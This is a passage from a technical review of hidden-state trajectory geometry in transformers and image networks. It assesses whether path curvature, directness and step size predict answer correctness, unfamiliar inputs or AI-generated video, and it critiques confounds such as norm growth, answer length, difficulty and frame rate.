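The following example is simple arithmetic, not a published result. Suppose a state starts at zero and each of 48 layers adds a vector of length 1, perpendicular to all earlier ones. After l layers, the state has length √l, and the cosine between it and the next state is

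√( l / (l + 1) )

If each layer adds a vector of the same length, at right angles to all earlier updates, the cosine similarity between consecutive hidden states is 0.71 after the first layer and 0.98 after the 24th. The path still turns by 90 degrees at every layer. A plot of the cosines would suggest that late layers do almost nothing, although each one changes the hidden state by as much as the first.

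The table adds two versions in which each step is longer than the last.

| Measure | Equal steps | Each step 1.1 times the last | Each step 1.5 times the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn at every layer | 90° | 90° | 90° |
| Cosine between the last two states | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.67 |
| End-to-end distance over path length | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.45 |
| The same ratio with all steps rescaled to length 1 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
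| Menger curvature at the last turn | 1.41 | 0.017 | Nearly 0 |

The last column is deliberately extreme, since its final step is almost 200 million times as long as its first, compared with 88 times in the middle column. The path becomes more direct because a few late steps make up most of its length. When each step is 1.5 times as long as the one before, the final five steps contain 87% of the total length, so the path is about as direct as a random walk of only a few steps.

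Norm growth therefore distorts path length, directness, Menger curvature on raw states and the cosine between neighboring states. It doesn't affect turning angles as long as the extra length doesn't favor any particular direction. But turning angles give a tiny early step as much weight as a huge late one.

A small angle between a token's states at different layers doesn't necessarily mean that those layers do little. In the example with equal steps, neighboring states are only 11.5 degrees apart at layer 24, purely because the sum has become long. This is a problem for one of Sun and colleagues' arguments. They treat small angles in the late layers as a sign that those layers do little, and in DeepSeek-7B they found that the angles fell below 36 degrees after the 18th layer. They also removed layers, which is a better test of how much the layers do.

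He and colleagues use both the average turn and the length-to-chord ratio, which is the inverse of directness. In the example, this ratio falls from 6.9 to 2.2 as growth increases. They compare words within one model, so growth that affects every word alike can't explain their results. But a word with unusually long late steps could get a lower ratio than another word with the same turns.

Di Sipio and colleagues avoid this problem because their random paths have the same step lengths as the real ones. Their result for BERT may have a different architectural cause. BERT normalizes the stream after each addition, which keeps the states at a roughly similar length, so the path stays close to the surface of a sphere. The state can't get further from its start than the sphere's diameter, however many layers the network has. A path that moves 15 degrees around the sphere at each layer turns only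 gently, but it returns to its start after 24 layers. This could explain why BERT's paths were so indirect despite having many flat turns.

Rescaling every state to length 1 is a poor correction for norm growth because it can bend a straight path. The path through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (1, 2) is straight, but after rescaling, its points lie on a circle and the path turns by 32 degrees. Rescaling the steps instead of the states removes the effect of growth on directness without changing the angles between steps.

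### Growth between layers and similar lengths within a layer

A sequence trajectory stays at one layer, so growth from layer to layer doesn't affect its angles if all states grow by the same factor. If all states at layer 30 are ten times as long as at layer 5, the whole path is ten times as large, but its angles are the same. This kind of norm growth therefore cannot explain why GPT-2 XL's sequence trajectories straighten towards the middle of the network. Growth that affects only some tokens can change the angles because it stretches some steps more than others, as the huge state of the first token does.

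*The Geometry of Harmful Intent* (2026) looks for harmful prompts by comparing the directions of their states, partly because plain distances would mix differences in meaning with the growth of the norm.

In *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (August 2026), Guda ran 40 prompts through seven language models and measured the state vector of each prompt's last token. At any given layer, these vectors had nearly the same length for all prompts, with a standard deviation of only 2.3% to 3.6% of the average. Vectors with thousands of roughly independent coordinates should have similar lengths, because unusually large and small values tend to balance out. This similarity between prompts at one layer is compatible with growth in length from layer to layer.

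The two findings are compatible because norm growth describes one input at different layers, while Guda describes different inputs at the same layer. For example, the lengths could be 10 ± 0.3 at an early layer and 100 ± 3 at a late one.

The result may not extend to other text, because the prompts were short questions, many differing only in wording, and only the last token was measured. The states of all the words in a long text may vary more. A few coordinates can also hide variation in the rest because they are extremely large in every input, as Guda acknowledges. Suppose one coordinate is always 100 and the others together have a length of 30 ± 6. The length of the whole state is then about 104 and varies by less than 2%, even though the length of the others varies by 20%.

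Guda also tested whether the length of the state affects the output. At an early layer, he removed the directions most closely tied to the prediction and to differences between prompts, then changed the remaining part of the state, which covers more than 99% of the dimensions. Halving the length of this part changed the output probabilities by 0.047 nats on average, while scrambling its direction changed them by 2.8 nats. Normalization probably explains much of the difference, since later layers rescale their inputs. The result supports measuring angles, although it concerns the direction of a state rather than the direction of a step.

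Large coordinates that hardly vary between inputs can also make a layer trajectory look straight. Suppose each layer writes a perpendicular vector of length 1, as before, and adds 2 units along one direction that is the same for every input. The cosine between successive steps is then 4/5, and the path turns by only 37 degrees. The path is straighter, but for a reason unrelated to the input. One can check for this by subtracting the average state at each layer, taken over many inputs, before measuring the path. In this example, the turns go back to 90 degrees.

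A strong shared direction could also explain why Pandey and colleagues measured turns far below 90 degrees in small language models. Growth in many unrelated directions can't explain turns that small. A shared direction alone would not explain why the angles differed between kinds of prompt.

### Equal steps along a line in image networks

The best evidence that training, and not only architecture, shapes layer trajectories comes from image classifiers. In *Residual Alignment*, Li and Papyan (2024) trained residual networks (ResNets) on five image datasets and found that, as an image passes through a trained network, its states lie at nearly equal intervals along a line.

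They traced this to how the network's blocks work together. (A block is a small group of layers with a residual connection around it.) For each block, they calculated the Jacobian, a matrix that describes how the block's output changes when its input changes slightly. A singular value decomposition splits this matrix into pairs of directions. A small change along the input direction produces a change along the output direction, and the singular value gives the size of the effect. In trained networks, three regularities appeared:

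- The strongest input and output directions nearly coincided, and they were nearly the same in different blocks.
- In fully connected networks, the number of directions with a substantial effect was no larger than the number of image classes.
- The largest singular value fell in proportion to depth, so that it was about 1/i in the i-th block.

Together, these regularities produce equal steps. If all blocks stretch the state along the same direction, the first doubles its length from 1 to 2, the second multiplies it by 1 + 1/2 to give 3, and the third multiplies it by 1 + 1/3 to give 4. Each block moves the state forward by 1 without turning it. Li and Papyan prove a version of this for networks with two classes, assuming that the Jacobians describe the blocks exactly.

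The alignment appeared only after training and only in networks with skip connections, so neither the architecture nor training produces it alone. The networks without skip connections had 8 blocks instead of 16 because deeper ones failed to train, but matching 8-block networks with skip connections did show alignment.

The link to generalization is weaker. Li and Papyan report that alignment occurs consistently in networks that generalize well, but the networks they studied vary widely in test accuracy, so alignment doesn't guarantee high accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the fully connected networks classified 58.3% of test images correctly and the best convolutional ones 88.5%. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, accuracies ranged from 30.4% to 62.6%. They measured alignment on training images and warn that the pattern may differ for other inputs. At the boundary between two classes, for example,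 the singular values followed a different pattern with depth.

Weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights, could explain straight paths for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. Suppose 16 blocks have to move a state a total distance of 16. If all steps point the same way, each needs a length of 1, and the squared lengths add up to 16. If the steps are perpendicular to each other, each needs a length of 4, and the sum is 256. A penalty on large outputs would therefore favor a straight path. Consistent with this, Li and Papyan found that strong weight decay increased the alignment. They also analyzed a simplified model that penalizes the Jacobians directly, and proved that one of its best solutions has all blocks aligned.

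Li and Papyan compare a trained network to a set of conveyor belts, one for each class. An image is misclassified when its state gets onto the wrong belt in the first few layers. If this picture is right, the later part of the path would be just as straight for a wrong answer as for a correct one.

### Coupled blocks in language models

In *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs*, Aubry, Meng and colleagues (2024) looked for similar structure in more than 30 language models. They calculated the Jacobian of each block for a token and checked how well the strongest directions of one block matched those of another. A coupling score of 1 means a perfect match. Different blocks were coupled in trained models but not in untrained ones. In two Pythia models, coupling increased throughout training.

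Trained models also had straighter layer trajectories than untrained ones. Aubry and colleagues measured this with the *line-shape score*, which rescales every step to length 1 and divides the number of steps by the distance between the trajectory's endpoints. Rescaling the steps prevents norm growth from affecting the score. A straight line scores 1, and the average was 4.25 in trained models and 6.54 in untrained ones.

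For perpendicular steps, the score is the square root of the number of steps, which is 5.7 for 32 layers and 8.9 for 80. The untrained average is in this range, so untrained models seem to take roughly random steps. Training clearly changes that, but the paths remain far from straight. In a model with 40 layers, a score of 4.25 means that the average cosine over all pairs of steps is only about 0.03. If only steps in nearby layers point in similar directions, the angle between neighboring steps could still be less than 70 degrees. In either case, the paths show the "considerable degree of linearity" that Aubry and colleagues describe only when compared with a random walk.

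The states were spaced differently than in image networks. In most of the trained language models, the length of the state grew by a similar percentage at each layer, whereas in untrained models each layer moved the state by a similar distance. Models therefore learn exponential growth during training, and it does not result automatically from adding each layer's output to the state.

Coupling could explain both the growth and the straightness. If every block stretches the state by half its length along the same direction, the length goes from 1 to 1.5 to 2.25, and the path is a straight line. Correcting for all norm growth could then remove part of the structure that the correction was meant to reveal. But this explanation probably doesn't apply to the whole network. In Llama 3.1 70B, Csordás and colleagues found that layer outputs in the first half, apart from an early phase, mostly pointed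 against the residual stream, partly erasing it, while those in the second half mostly pointed along it.

Across the models, coupling accounted for about 80% of the variation (R² = 0.8) in the average score on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a set of six benchmarks. It predicted the score better than the number of parameters, the number of layers or the width of the stream.

This comparison doesn't account for the amount of training, which is a likely confound. The Pythia models were trained on 0.3 trillion tokens and scored between 33 and 39, while Llama-3 8B was trained on 15 trillion tokens and scored 62. Since coupling increases during training, longer training could raise both coupling and the score without one causing the other. Better training data might do the same.

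The models are also not independent of each other. They include five sizes of Pythia, four of GPT-2 and several versions of Llama, and models from one family share much of their design and data. The reported p-value of about one in a billion therefore overstates the certainty. The researchers also ran some models with 7 billion parameters or more at reduced numerical precision to calculate the Jacobians, which could have affected coupling differently in large and small models.

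Aubry and colleagues also trained three image transformers on CIFAR-10 and compared coupling with test accuracy at checkpoints from epoch 50 to epoch 550. The relation was even stronger (R² = 0.93), but this experiment has the same weakness, since both quantities rise during training.

Even a sound correlation between coupling and performance would not show that straighter paths correlate with better performance. Coupled blocks produce a straight path only if the state already points along one of their shared directions. Suppose two shared directions grow by factors of 2 and 1.5 per layer. A state that starts at (1, 1) moves to (2, 1.5) and then to (4, 2.25), so its path turns by 6 degrees even though the coupling is perfect. With more directions and both positive and negative effects, the turns can be much larger.

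A more direct test would be to train models of the same size on the same data for the same time and change only the coupling. Stochastic depth, which skips blocks at random during training, might make this possible, because Li and Papyan found that it strengthened alignment in ResNets. The three image transformers differed in how often they skipped blocks, but three networks are too few to separate the effect of coupling from that of skipping.

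## Whether trajectory shape shows that an answer is right

A correlation across models, such as the one between coupling and benchmark scores, can't show whether a particular answer is right. Trajectory shape can show this only if some feature of it differs between right and wrong answers from the same model. To be useful, that feature must also add information beyond the answer's length and the model's confidence in it, which are easier to compute.

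### Layer trajectories bend more on some prompts

Pandey and colleagues report 41 to 48 degrees per layer for analogy and reasoning together, but in their detailed results only multi-step reasoning prompts reached those values. Each row of the table covers 30 prompts and gives the range across three models with up to 1.5 billion parameters.

| Kind of prompt | Example | Average turn per layer |
|---|---|---|
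| Rewordings | "a large gray cat" | 15–18° |
| Single concepts | "cat" | 28–31° |
| Ambiguous words | "The bat flew at night" | 32–35° |
| Analogies | "king is to queen as man is to" | 33–37° |
| Multi-step reasoning | "All mammals breathe air. Dolphins are mammals. Therefore dolphins" | 41–48° |

The top two rows don't fit the idea that bending measures the complexity of the computation. A model hardly needs to compute more for "cat" than for "a large gray cat", yet the paths for single concepts turned almost twice as much. The method may explain this, because the researchers used one token's state for one-word prompts and the average over all tokens for longer ones. Averaging cancels movements specific to individual tokens, which usually makes a path straighter. The paths for reasoning prompts curved most despite the averaging, so averaging probably doesn't explain their high curvature.

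In untrained networks, curvature differed by less than 3 degrees between kinds of prompt, so the differences in trained networks come from training. But judging by the examples, the reasoning prompts are also the longest, and the study has no prompts of equal length that don't require reasoning. The caption of one plot about ambiguous words refers to "mock data", so the numbers need an independent check. Most importantly, Pandey and colleagues did not test whether the models completed the prompts correctly, and even if bending marks extra work, that work may still produce a wrong answer.

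In *Curved Inference*, Manson (2025) kept most of each sentence fixed and changed a word or two. There were 20 sets of prompts, each with a neutral version and four loaded ones. For example, "repeatedly" in "practice your delivery repeatedly" was replaced with "nervously", "desperately", "eagerly" or "passionately". In LLaMA3.2-3b, curvature increased with the strength of the wording. Curvature also changed in Gemma3-1b, but it differed less between the moderate and strong versions.

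Manson's curvature is not a plain angle. With v for the velocity of the state across layers and a for its acceleration, it is

κ = √( ‖a‖² ‖v‖² − (a · v)² ) / ‖v‖³

Like Menger curvature, κ depends on both turning and step length. Manson also measures distances by their effect on output token scores, so the values aren't comparable with those of Pandey and colleagues.

The extra bending began at the changed word and could not have begun earlier, because these models never pass information back to earlier tokens. The changed words may also differ from the neutral ones in how common they are and how well they fit the sentence. There is no right or wrong way to continue "practice your delivery desperately", so the experiment connects curvature with a prompt's content but not with correctness.

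*How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* (2026) compares right and wrong answers. After a correct and an incorrect answer token, the model's state had moved about equally far at each depth examined, but in different directions. The angle between these directions compares two paths, rather than successive steps of one path, so both paths could be equally straight. Measuring it also requires both paths, so it is of little use for checking a single answer. The study found no causal effect when it patched single layers by copying activations from one run into the other. The paper's symbol κ, which often denotes curvature, seems to stand for the correct token's share of the probability given to the two answers.

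### How length changes the path of a written answer

When a model writes out its reasoning, the paths also differ in length, which affects their directness (end-to-end distance divided by path length). A random walk has a directness of about 0.16 over 40 steps and 0.05 over 400. If the path for a hard problem has 400 steps and a directness of 0.07, it is less direct than a 40-step random walk but more direct than a 400-step one.

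To correct for this, Gjølbye and colleagues fitted a line for each model and layer that predicts directness from the logarithm of the answer's length. They then correlated the residuals with problem difficulty, estimated from how often 32 models solved each of 1,500 problems. In each of six comparisons, they compared a model trained for reasoning with an ordinary instruction-tuned model from the same family.

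In programming, the correction changed the median correlation between difficulty and directness from −0.73 to +0.41 in the reasoning models. In the ordinary models, the corrected median was −0.04. In logic puzzles, the corrected medians were almost the same in both groups, at +0.26 and +0.24. In mathematics, the corrected correlations were weak, with medians of +0.05 and −0.11.

The result also depends on the correction for length. Using one over the square root of the length gave results close to the original ones (a rank correlation of 0.96). Fitting the logarithm of directness gave results unrelated to the original ones (−0.003), and comparing answers within bands of similar length largely reversed the order (−0.62). Gjølbye and colleagues report that the gap between reasoning and ordinary models in programming remained under all four corrections, though its size varied.

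A second measure, the variability of Menger curvature along the path, was more stable across corrections. On harder programming problems, curvature varied less in the reasoning models (−0.52) but not in the ordinary ones (−0.02). However, the main correction didn't remove all of this measure's dependence on length.

After the correction, trajectory shape is still related to the difficulty of the problem, not to the correctness of the answer. In programming, reasoning models followed more direct paths on harder problems, which models get wrong more often, so a direct path is hardly a sign that the answer is right. The relation between directness and difficulty also held among wrong answers, although more weakly than among right ones. Gjølbye and colleagues say that these statistics don't directly measure the quality of reasoning.

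### Right answers or easy questions

In *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026) predicted whether answers were correct directly from trajectories. Three sizes of Qwen2.5 answered 86 mathematics problems three times each, half from the easiest level of the MATH500 benchmark and half from the hardest. The researchers trained a classifier on some of the problems and tested it on others.

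They report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC was between 0.85 and 0.90 for complete answers and between 0.77 and 0.88 for the first fifth of each answer.

Masoomi and colleagues reduced the states to 15 dimensions, then gave the classifier the path's average position, its spread, its first and last states, its average velocity, and the average and variability of its speed. None of these inputs is a turning angle. The average velocity depends only on the two end states and the number of steps, so most of the inputs describe where the path is, and the rest describe how fast it moves.

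The mix of very easy and very hard questions makes the result hard to interpret. The table's last column shows how well one could predict correctness from a question's level alone, calculated from the success rates in the second and third columns.

| Model | Right on easy questions | Right on hard questions | AUROC, trajectory | AUROC, level alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion parameters | 64% | 12% | 0.88 | 0.78 |
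| 1.5 billion | 85% | 17% | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| 7 billion | 96% | 48% | 0.90 | 0.80 |

For the middle model, the trajectory predicted correctness hardly better than the question's difficulty level did. The states contain information about difficulty, since the number of dimensions needed to cover most of a path's variance separated easy from hard questions with an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.96. The classifier may have learned mainly to recognize hard questions, which it could partly do from the first state, before the model had begun reasoning.

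Sun, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories*, found that right and wrong solutions follow similar paths early on and diverge in the late steps. Their features predicted correctness before the reasoning ended, with an AUROC of up to 0.87. If right and wrong solutions start out alike, an early signal like the one in Masoomi and colleagues' data probably comes from the question, although the two studies used different models and problems.

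*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) makes the same objection to pooling different questions and instead compares several reasoning paths for the same question. This design is better because it holds difficulty constant. Masoomi and colleagues had only three answers per question, and for most questions the three were all right or all wrong.

They did not compare their classifier with answer length. Even "the first fifth" of an answer depends on length, because it can't be measured until the model has finished. A stricter test using only the first 64 tokens still gave 0.80 to 0.88, so the classifier doesn't need the length, but the test doesn't remove the effect of difficulty.

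The classifier beat output confidence. For the largest model's complete answers, it scored 0.91, compared with 0.62 for the entropy of the token probabilities and 0.84 for the best score from LLM-Check, an earlier method for detecting errors. For the smallest model, the lead was smaller, with 0.86 for the classifier and 0.83 for the best of the other scores, and the confidence intervals overlapped. The comparison also favors the trajectory classifier because it was trained on labelled answers, while the other scores were mostly fixed formulas. A fairer comparison would use a classifier trained on entropy and length. The method also worked on new questions from the same benchmark, but Masoomi and colleagues did not test it on other subjects or model families.

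### Step size and answer length

Furuya and Tanimura (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning*, needed no labelled answers for their score, StALT. They calculated it in three steps:

- At every layer, measure the distance between each token's state and the previous token's state.
- Average these distances over the layers, giving more weight to layers that change the token's state most.
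- Average the result over all tokens in the answer.

StALT therefore measures the size of the steps, not their direction. The weights rise exponentially with step size, so a layer that moves the state 10 units further than another gets about 22,000 times the weight. Updates tend to be longer in late layers, so one or two late layers may largely determine the score.

In models trained for reasoning, larger steps were usually associated with right answers. The table compares StALT's AUROC with three other scores on MATH-500 and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The length score ranks shorter answers as more likely to be right. Chain-of-Embedding is an earlier method that combines the size and angle of a state's changes from layer to layer. Llama-3.1-8B is the only model in the table without reasoning training.

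| Benchmark and model | Length | Entropy | Chain-of-Embedding | StALT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.74 |
| MATH-500, gpt-oss-20b | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.60 |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-8B | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 0.72 |
| GPQA-Diamond, gpt-oss-20b | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
| GPQA-Diamond, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.54 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

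Across five reasoning models on these two benchmarks and GSM8K, StALT predicted correctness better than entropy in 14 of 15 comparisons. Compared with answer length, it did better in five, tied in two and did worse in eight. Counting tokens would usually work about as well, and it doesn't require access to the model's states. With Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, though, StALT still predicted correctness among answers of similar length, so combining the two might work better than using either alone.

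Chain-of-Embedding, which uses the shape of layer trajectories, had an AUROC of 0.29 with one reasoning model, meaning that it ranked a wrong answer above a right one 71% of the time. On the same benchmark, it scored 0.71 with SmolLM3-3B, another reasoning model. A rule about trajectory shape learned from one model could therefore be worse than guessing when applied to another.

StALT transferred between reasoning models to some extent, but was weak in models without reasoning training and on questions that mainly test knowledge. Its relation to accuracy also changes when the model changes. When Furuya and Tanimura fine-tuned Qwen3-4B on solutions to a set of mathematics problems and tested it on the same problems, accuracy improved slightly while StALT fell steadily.

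Similarly, when Furuya and Tanimura put worked solutions in the prompt, accuracy rose but StALT fell among both right and wrong answers. Its overall average fell at first, then recovered only because right answers, which have higher scores, became more common. They conclude that StALT reflects how much the model has to work out for itself. If so, a low score could mean either that the model failed to reason or that it didn't need to.

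### Reversals between turns of a conversation

Only one of these predictors uses turning angles directly. *Geometry of Divergence* takes one state per conversation turn, at the end of the user's message. Its "temporal curvature" is the cosine between successive steps, so higher values mean straighter paths.

The study covers mathematics, programming and two simulated customer-service tasks, one for an airline and one for a shop. The cosine was higher on average in successful conversations in all six combinations of task and model, by 0.030 to 0.148. This means the trajectory turned more sharply in failed conversations, by roughly 2 to 8.5 degrees. The study gives no AUROC for these differences, so it is unclear how often the cosine would identify a failing conversation correctly.

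Failed conversations were also longer, because the model retried and got stuck. The researchers indexed the states by turn and argue that this removes the effect of length. It does when they compare the same turn in different conversations, but an average over a whole conversation still includes more late turns when the conversation is long. Some of the difference in the cosine may also reflect a different mix of actions. In the airline task, 24% of three-turn sequences in failed conversations consisted only of replies to the user, compared with 9% in successful ones.

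The researchers then used the signal to decide when Qwen3 models should write out their reasoning before acting. The table gives the average success rate across the two customer-service tasks and two model sizes.

| When the model reasons before acting | Average success |
|---|---|
| Never | 24.1% |
| In the first two turns | 34.9% |
| In every turn | 35.3% |
| In the first two turns, and when the states spread out quickly | 38.1% |
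| In the first two turns, and when the path reverses sharply | 39.4% |

The study's headline rise from 24.1% to 39.6% comes from using the better of the two triggers in each setting. Most of that gain comes from reasoning in the first two turns, which doesn't require measuring the path. The reversal trigger adds about 4.5 points and uses fewer tokens.

Even these points may not come from detecting failure. The states spread out faster in successful conversations than in failed ones, so the trigger for quick spreading should have fired more when things were going well, yet it helped almost as much as the reversal trigger. Reasoning in some of the later turns may help regardless of which turns are chosen, and a control that chose the same number of turns at random would test this. The study also has no comparison with output confidence. The best cosine threshold varied between −0.10 and −0.20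 across the four settings, so a new task would probably require some tuning.

### Choosing among supplied answers

The best evidence of transfer to new tasks comes from a detector that reads layer trajectories. *Reasoning Errors Have a Region and a Direction in the Residual-Stream Trajectory* (August 2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B a question together with each of several possible answers. The detector scored each answer from the model's states, and the study measured how often the right answer scored highest.

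The detector builds on an earlier one that uses the complete vector of the state's change from each layer to the next. These vectors contain far more information than the angles between them. Gjølbye and colleagues note that in the earlier work, complete vectors predicted valid reasoning better than single-number descriptions of the movement did.

The August study argues that the changes are hard to interpret without knowing where they start, so it adds two descriptions of the state's location. The first is which of 128 regions the state falls in. The second is the state's direction from the origin, as distinct from the direction in which the path moves. The study leaves out finer details because a detector given the full state may learn the wording of the answers instead of what makes them right.

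When trained only on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the new detector chose the right answer 75.2% of the time on seven other benchmarks, compared with 63.2% for the movement-only detector and 64.1% for a simple classifier on the state at one layer. The new detector also had the highest average on unseen benchmarks when trained on any of five other benchmarks, beating the movement-only detector by 7 to 10 points. The improvement therefore comes from where the states are and doesn't depend on whether the path is straight.

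Confidence was a weaker rival on reasoning than on facts. Choosing the answer to which the model itself gave the highest probability was about 18 points less accurate than the detector on the reasoning benchmarks. But on three tests in which the wrong options are correct sentences with one fact changed, the model's own probabilities did better:

| Test | Detector | Model's own probability |
|---|---|---|
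| FACTOR-wiki | 51.9% | 57.9% |
| FACTOR-news | 58.2% | 72.3% |
| FACTOR-expert | 69.5% | 74.6% |

On VitaminC, where the task is to check a claim against evidence, the detector was slightly ahead, at 67.1% to 65.1%. Its training included no factual tests, so these results still show some transfer.

The researchers excluded two benchmarks because always choosing the shortest answer was right 89% and 96% of the time. On the benchmarks they kept, the shortest answer was right less often than chance. A preference for short answers therefore can't explain good results on those benchmarks, but a preference for long ones could still help.

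The detector requires a benchmark with known answers, separate training for each language model, and a run of the model for every candidate answer. The tests covered only questions with exactly one right answer among the options. The detector ranks the options against each other, so it would still select one if all of them were wrong.

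## Whether trajectory shape warns of unfamiliar inputs or poor generalization

A network that is usually right can still fail on kinds of input that were missing from its training data. Trajectory shape might help predict these failures in two ways. A monitor could use it to flag an unusual input before anyone relies on the output, which requires a score that separates unusual inputs from familiar ones within one network. Developers could also measure trajectory shape on familiar data to forecast how well a network will do on new data. This requires a measure that ranks networks correctly, even if it can't be used to judge any single input.

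### Unfamiliar math problems

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Embedding Trajectory for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Mathematical Reasoning*, developed a score for language models that solve math problems. They call it the trajectory volatility score and calculate it in four steps:

- At each layer, average the model's states over all tokens of its answer, which gives one point per layer.
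- Fit a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution to the points that familiar problems produce at that layer.
- Measure how far the new point is from the center of this distribution, using the squared Mahalanobis distance. This distance gives more weight to deviations in directions in which familiar points vary little.
- Take the size of the change in this distance from each layer to the next, and average these changes.

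If the distances at four layers are 4, 5, 4 and 5, every change is 1, so the score is 1. If they are 4, 9, 3 and 12, the changes are 5, 6 and 9, which average to a score of 6.7. The score doesn't use turning angles. It also doesn't measure how unusual the path is overall, because an answer with a distance of 50 at every layer would score 0.

The researchers fine-tuned two models on MultiArith, a set of 600 arithmetic word problems, and mixed its test problems with unfamiliar ones. The unfamiliar problems were either "near", taken from five other sets of word problems, or "far", taken from five areas of harder mathematics, such as geometry and precalculus. The table gives results for Llama2-7B. False alarms are the share of familiar problems flagged when the threshold is low enough to catch 95% of the unfamiliar ones.

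| Score | AUROC, far | False alarms, far | AUROC, near | False alarms, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectory volatility | 0.99 | 5% | 0.93 | 28% |
| Improbability of the answer (perplexity) | 0.86 | 53% | 0.59 | 86% |
| Distance of the question from familiar ones | 0.76 | 68% | 0.60 | 85% |
| Distance of the answer from familiar ones | 0.75 | 75% | 0.45 | 86% |

The volatility score is clearly the best of the four, but most of its alarms would be false if unfamiliar inputs were rare. Suppose 1 in 100 problems is unfamiliar. Out of 10,000 problems, the "near" threshold would catch 95 of the 100 unfamiliar ones but also flag about 2,800 familiar ones, so only about 1 alarm in 30 would be correct. In the "far" case, about 1 alarm in 6 would be correct.

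Up to about the 20th of Llama2-7B's 32 layers, the states changed by similar amounts for both kinds of problem. After that, the changes soon became small again for familiar problems but stayed large for unfamiliar ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has mostly finished solving a familiar problem by then. The form of the answers could also explain part of the difference. Answers to easy arithmetic problems used only 14 distinct tokens, while algebra answers used 107, so unusual symbols could be enough to identify many of the "far" problems. Such symbols are less likely to explain the "near" results, because those answers are mostly plain numbers too.

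The theoretical argument for the score is weak because it treats the states at different layers as independent, although residual connections make neighboring states similar. The score also poorly predicts whether the model's answer is right, with a correlation of at most about 0.16.

### Comparing an image with the typical curve

Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues (2023), in *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection*, take a similar approach to image classifiers. At each layer, they average the features of all training images in a class to get a prototype. They then measure how far a new image's features extend in the direction of each prototype, and average these lengths, weighted by the network's class probabilities. This gives one number per layer, which they divide by the largest value among the training images. The resulting numbers form a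 curve across the layers.

The final score multiplies this curve by the average curve of the training images, layer by layer, and adds up the products. A low total marks the image as unfamiliar. The score hardly depends on the curve's shape. For example, suppose the average curve rises from 0.5 to 0.6 to 0.8. An image whose curve matches it exactly scores 0.25 + 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.25. An image whose curve falls from 0.9 to 0.8 to 0.4 scores 0.45 + 0.48 + 0.32, which is also 1.25.

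Dadalto and colleagues acknowledge that the score is equivalent to a linear model, and the order of the layers doesn't affect it. They report better average detection than twelve earlier methods, with ImageNet or CIFAR-10 as the familiar data. This result supports combining information from many layers, but it isn't evidence that the shape of the path matters.

### Telling generated videos from real ones

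The most direct use of turning angles is in detecting AI-generated video. In *AI-Generated Video Detection via Perceptual Straightening*, Internò, Geirhos and colleagues (2025) reasoned that an encoder trained on natural images should trace smoother paths for real videos than for generated ones. Their detector, ReStraV, samples 24 frames from two seconds of video, runs them through DINOv2, and calculates the length of each step and the angle at each turn. A small neural network then classifies the video from 21 numbers: the first seven lengths, the first six angles, and the average, variance, minimum and maximum of both the lengths and the angles.

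On a test set with five video generators, ReStraV classified 94% of videos correctly in the paper's detailed results (the abstract gives 97%), with an AUROC of 0.99. Accuracy was lower for generators missing from its training data, at 80% for Sora and 83% for Veo3. ReStraV is a classifier trained on real and generated videos, not a general detector of unfamiliar inputs. For example, a real video played backwards has the same angles as the original, even if it shows a broken cup reassembling itself.

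The cleanest test of curvature used pairs of real and generated videos that began with the same frames. Internò and colleagues labelled the video with the higher average angle as generated. This was correct for 97.5% of the pairs with Pika, 94.9% with Runway and 99.0% with Sora. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a model that can process video, was correct for 80.5%, 74.8% and 55.6%. However, choosing between two matched videos is easier than judging a single one, and videos that begin with the same frames may still differ in frame rate or compression.

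Detection didn't depend on whether an encoder straightens videos relative to their pixels. Across 14 encoders, the correlation between this straightening and the gap in curvature between generated and real videos was only −0.13. Encoders modelled on human vision straightened both kinds of video the most, and left the generated ones slightly less curved. In DINOv2, generated videos turned by 45 degrees more on average than real ones. Impossible events raised curvature by only a few degrees in *GEOPHYS*, so ReStraV is probably responding to something other than implausible physics.

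With other encoders, however, generated videos are less curved than real ones. Jang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MAST*, measured angles with X-CLIP, which shares information between frames. Curvature was lower for all eight sources of generated video, by 8 degrees for Sora and up to 46 for MoonValley. *EA-Swin* (2026) also reports smoother paths for generated videos in V-JEPA 2, but based only on visual inspection of a two-dimensional map.

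Flicker could explain the reversal if it causes sharp turns in DINOv2, which encodes each frame separately, while video encoders smooth it out. But Jang and colleagues also found that the pixels themselves changed more slowly and smoothly in clips from the four generators they examined, which is the opposite of what flicker would produce.

### Frame rate as a hidden clue

Some of ReStraV's accuracy may come from differences in frame rate. It uses 24 frames from two seconds of video, or 12 per second. A clip with 8 frames per second has only 16 different frames in that time, so at least eight of the 24 must be repeats. A repeated frame produces a step of zero length, which is easy to recognize from the minimum step length alone.

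Cakiroglu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Real Clips Came From*, found that this happens mostly to generated videos in GenVidBench, a widely used test collection. Its real clips run at 30 frames per second, while four of the five generators they could compare produce 8 to 10. When they converted every clip to 8 frames per second and a common format, ReStraV's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.60. The same features separated two collections of real videos almost as well (0.59), so hardly any sign of generation was left.

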